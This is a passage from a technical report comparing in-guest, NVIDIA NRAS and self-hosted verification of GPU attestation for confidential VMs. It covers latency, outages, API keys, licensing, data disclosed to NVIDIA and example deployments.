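No published measurement appears to separate the time for collecting evidence, checking it in the guest and calling NRAS. The number of network requests gives a rough idea. Gu and colleagues found that the in-guest verifier asks the OCSP service about each certificate. Below the root, NVIDIA issues three certificates in the device chain and four in each RIM, so one GPU needs up to 11 OCSP requests and two RIM downloads. If each request took 50 milliseconds and the verifier sent them one at a time, the network delay would be:

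13 × 0.05 s = 0.65 s

With NRAS, the guest sends one request and NVIDIA's servers make the other requests needed for verification, so NRAS is probably faster for a guest far from those servers, unless the service is busy. An operator can check this by timing `nvattest collect-evidence` and then `nvattest attest` with each verifier type, starting with empty caches.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no delay to individual inference requests. Repeating it also takes little time. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, each VM attests again about every 72 minutes. At 8.3 seconds per check, attestation would take 0.19% of the time even if the workload stopped during each check.

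Bodea and colleagues suggest caching attestation reports to avoid most of the delay. This works for a model file that does not change, but a cached GPU report contains an old nonce, so it cannot show the GPU's present state.

Confidential mode reduces performance far more than verifying the GPU does. Schambach and colleagues measured 35% to 63% lower throughput for a language model than in an ordinary VM with GPU confidential mode off. The loss was largest when the GPU handled few requests at once. Customers lose throughput whichever verifier they choose.

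### When NVIDIA's services are down

A confidential VM can boot without contacting NVIDIA, but if the verifier then cannot finish and the startup script fails closed, the customer has a running VM without a usable GPU. Workloads that started before the outage keep running until their next check.

| Service that is down | Check in the guest or by a self-hosted verifier | Check by NRAS |
|---|---|---|
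| NRAS | Continues | Fails |
| RIM service | Fails, unless the verifier has its own copies of the RIMs | Fails, unless NRAS has its own copies |
| OCSP service | Fails, unless the verifier accepts cached answers | Fails |

A startup script can try NRAS first and use the local verifier if NRAS does not answer. This is safe because the local verifier runs the same checks, whereas failing open would skip them. The fallback helps only when NRAS alone is down, and a client who requires NVIDIA's signature still has to wait for NRAS. The script should use a new nonce for each attempt and wait for a random, increasing time between attempts, so hundreds of VMs don't all retry at once.

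In its service level agreement, NVIDIA (2025) sets a target of 99% availability per calendar month for customers with a Confidential Computing subscription. In a 30-day month, that allows 7.2 hours of downtime. The actual downtime could be longer, because NVIDIA does not count outages shorter than 15 minutes or those caused by planned or unplanned maintenance, cyberattacks or internet faults.

NVIDIA counts the service as available when a health endpoint, an address that reports the service's condition, returns anything other than a server error. That endpoint could respond normally while attestation requests fail. The agreement refers to a single endpoint, so it is unclear whether an outage of only the RIM or OCSP service would count as downtime.

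NVIDIA compensates customers for outages only by extending their subscriptions. A ten-hour outage in a 30-day month would reduce availability to 98.6%, and the customer would have two months from the start of the incident to claim ten more hours of subscription. For critical faults, NVIDIA aims to find a resolution within 24 hours but does not guarantee it. An operator who cannot wait that long should keep spare VMs running that have already passed attestation.

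### API keys

NVIDIA announced that NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service would require an API key from 15 August 2025. Customers create the key through an NVIDIA GPU Cloud account. In the same notice, NVIDIA wrote that it would limit the rate of requests without a valid key, which implies it would still answer them.

Rate limiting seems to have happened, at least for NRAS. In documentation from June 2026, Intel warns that without a key, NRAS may throttle requests and does not guarantee availability. Intel strongly recommends a key for production and lets customers include one in a request to Trust Authority, which forwards the key to NRAS.

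In-guest verification also needs the key, because it uses the RIM and OCSP services. Rate limits may affect it more than verification through NRAS, because it sends more requests. If 200 single-GPU VMs restart after a power failure, they could send 2,600 requests for local checks but only 200 to NRAS. NVIDIA's notice does not give the limit, so an operator should test a mass restart beforehand.

The guest needs the API key before it can check its GPU. The key should not be in an unencrypted disk image, where the host could read it. The customer can send the guest the key after checking the CPU quote, or give it to a self-hosted verifier so that the guest never has it. Someone who stole the key could use up the customer's request allowance but could not forge a verdict.

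### The licence

NVIDIA's terms, updated in September 2026, require a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing software and services, while development use is free. The terms cover the Attestation SDK, Trust Outpost, the RIM service and the OCSP service as well as NRAS, so checking the GPU in the guest doesn't avoid the licence. Even a customer who wrote their own verifier would need RIMs and revocation status from the covered services.

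The price depends on the customer's order and is not stated in the terms. Under the terms, a customer must keep records of production use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards, and NVIDIA can audit them, normally no more than once a year. A customer that has underpaid by more than 5% also pays the reasonable cost of the audit.

The terms of NVIDIA's free research and development tier exclude production use, enterprise support and the service level agreement (NVIDIA, 2025). A company that builds its startup script with free access should therefore arrange the paid licence before launch, or it will have no claim if an outage stops its service.

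### What NVIDIA learns

None of the arrangements requires the customer to send prompts, training data or model weights to NVIDIA, but NVIDIA can still tell from the requests which GPU the customer is using and when.

| Information | Check in the guest | Check by NRAS | Self-hosted verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The guest's or its proxy's | That of whoever calls NRAS | The verifier's |
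| Driver and VBIOS versions | Yes, from the RIM requests | Yes, from the report | Yes, from the RIM requests |
| Identity of the GPU | Yes, from the OCSP request for its certificate | Yes, from the certificate itself | Yes, from the OCSP request |
| Full list of measurements | No | Yes | No |
| Customer's account | Yes, if the request includes an API key | Yes, if the request includes an API key | Yes, if the request includes an API key |

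A local check therefore hides the measurements from NVIDIA but not the GPU's identity. Combined with the API key, the certificate's serial number could show NVIDIA that one customer used a particular GPU on Monday and another used it on Tuesday. There is no evidence that NVIDIA compiles such histories, but local verification may not be enough for a customer who wants to hide when or where it runs its workloads. If several companies shared a verifier, NVIDIA would find it harder to tell which of them used which GPU, because all their requests would come from one address and one account.

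Under its current terms, NVIDIA will collect service metadata, device attestation data and telemetry from the Attestation SDK, and "may also collect" internet addresses and information that identifies the GPU. In the November 2025 version, the wording for addresses and GPU identifiers was "will collect" (NVIDIA, 2025). The change makes little practical difference, because the services need this information to respond to requests.

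The current terms do not define the telemetry, so a security team that plans to use NVIDIA's SDK on a sensitive network should first run it in a test VM and record its outgoing connections. The terms also allow NVIDIA to collect the GPU's identity "key pair". This most likely means the public key and certificate, since the attestation interface does not return the private key.

### A tenant who wants its own VM to refuse a bad GPU

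Suppose a company rents a confidential VM with one H100 to fine-tune a model on its own records, and nobody else needs proof that the GPU is genuine.

1. The guest's own startup script will act on the verdict. It can read the local verifier's result directly, so the company doesn't need a signed token.
2. The company checks the CPU quote from its own office before sending the key that decrypts the records. The quote has to cover the driver, the verifier and the startup script.
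3. NRAS would add little protection once the quote covers that software. It would receive the full attestation report, and its outages could stop the VM from starting work.
4. The script runs `nvattest` with the OCSP nonce on and a policy that requires a successful measurement result and minimum driver and VBIOS versions.

This company should use in-guest verification. Startup will take a few seconds longer if the published timings are typical. The company also needs an API key and probably a paid licence, because it is using the system in production.

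The exception is a company that will not keep its verifier up to date. NRAS would at least check the GPU with current code, though the driver in a neglected guest would still be out of date.

### A service whose clients want proof

A company that runs a medical language model for hospitals has a harder task, because the hospitals want proof before they send prompts and do not control the machine.

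Each hospital needs the CPU quote in any case, to cover the kernel driver and the key for the encrypted connection.

A hospital would also need to know which verifier to expect before accepting a local verdict. It would have to run its own verifier to check the raw evidence, probably with its own API key. An NRAS token is easier to check because the hospital needs only NVIDIA's public keys and a policy.

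The company should therefore provide an NRAS token with a CPU quote. On Intel machines, if the hospitals accept Intel's signature for both the CPU and the GPUs, it could instead use Trust Authority, which returns one token for the CPU and up to eight GPUs. The company should also offer the raw GPU evidence, so that a cautious hospital can check a sample with its own verifier.

With 1,000 clients a minute, a separate GPU report for each would be slow and could run into NRAS's rate limits. The company can combine the clients' nonces in a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises many values in one hash:

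1. The server collects the nonces that arrive during one minute.
2. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one 32-byte value remains.
3. It uses that value as the nonce for the GPU report and puts the same value in the CPU quote, next to the hash of the connection key.
4. It sends each client the token, the quote and the hashes needed to recalculate the final value from that client's own nonce.

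With 1,000 clients, each client needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One NRAS request gives all 1,000 proof of a recent check. A client may wait up to a minute before the check begins, which is acceptable at the start of a session but not for every prompt.

A larger service could run its own verifier. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes. A service inside a confidential VM checks the CPU and GPU evidence of the other machines and gives those that pass certificates and model keys. It also signs a list of attested machines and, on request, a statement that a machine's attestation is still recent. Clients can rely on its signature or check the evidence themselves.

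In this design, clients no longer need NRAS's verdict but have to trust the verifier's code, so they should attest the verifier too. The three people who describe it work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, so an independent review would be sensible before using the design for hospital data. For a company with a few servers, NRAS and a CPU quote require much less work.

### A disconnected site with valuable model weights

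Suppose a laboratory keeps the weights of an expensive model at a site with no outside connection. The weights are encrypted on disk, and a different company maintains the GPU servers.

1. The site cannot reach NRAS, so the check has to run inside the site.
2. The laboratory needs a key server in any case, to check the CPU quote before releasing the decryption key. The same server can check the GPU evidence by its own clock.
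3. The laboratory runs that server itself, because the maintenance company could otherwise approve its own machines.
4. If the laboratory can import revocation answers only once a week, it should start long jobs on the delivery day, while the answers are still valid, instead of accepting expired answers for the rest of the week.
5. It imports revocation answers for spare GPUs as well. Otherwise, a replacement GPU fitted at night could not start work until the next delivery.
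6. It runs a second key server. A failure of the only one would stop every new job, just as an NRAS outage does elsewhere.

The laboratory should therefore use self-hosted verification. An in-guest check can run first and stop a faulty GPU early, but it should not decide whether the guest receives the key. Production use still requires the paid licence, and the site has to make its records available for an audit.

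The weights also need physical protection, because attestation does not stop the maintenance company's technicians from probing the memory bus. The laboratory should lock the server racks and supervise repairs.

### The three arrangements compared

The 1.16-second figure in the table is the combined time for the CPU and GPU in the EnclaveX test, which skipped some checks. The table omits the 8.3 seconds measured by Bodea and colleagues because they do not say which arrangement they used.

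| | In-guest verification | NRAS | Self-hosted verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the verifier | The guest's code, which the CPU quote must cover | NVIDIA's online service | Whoever runs the verifier |
| Freshness of revocation data | Current if the OCSP nonce is on; otherwise as old as the cached answer | Current when NRAS checks, then as old as the token | Current if connected with the nonce on; otherwise as old as the last import |
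| Offline use | Possible with imported collateral, but the host controls the clock | Impossible | Possible with imported collateral and the verifier's own clock |
| Latency | No separate measurement; up to 13 network requests for one GPU | No separate measurement; one request from the guest | 1.16 s in one test on a single host |
| Disclosure to NVIDIA | GPU identity, software versions, the guest's or proxy's address | The same kinds of information, plus the full report | GPU identity, software versions, the verifier's address |
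| Proof to outsiders | Only with a CPU quote that covers the verifier and its signing key | A token that anyone can check, but a CPU quote must cover the driver | Direct proof for whoever runs it; others must trust that party or attest the verifier |
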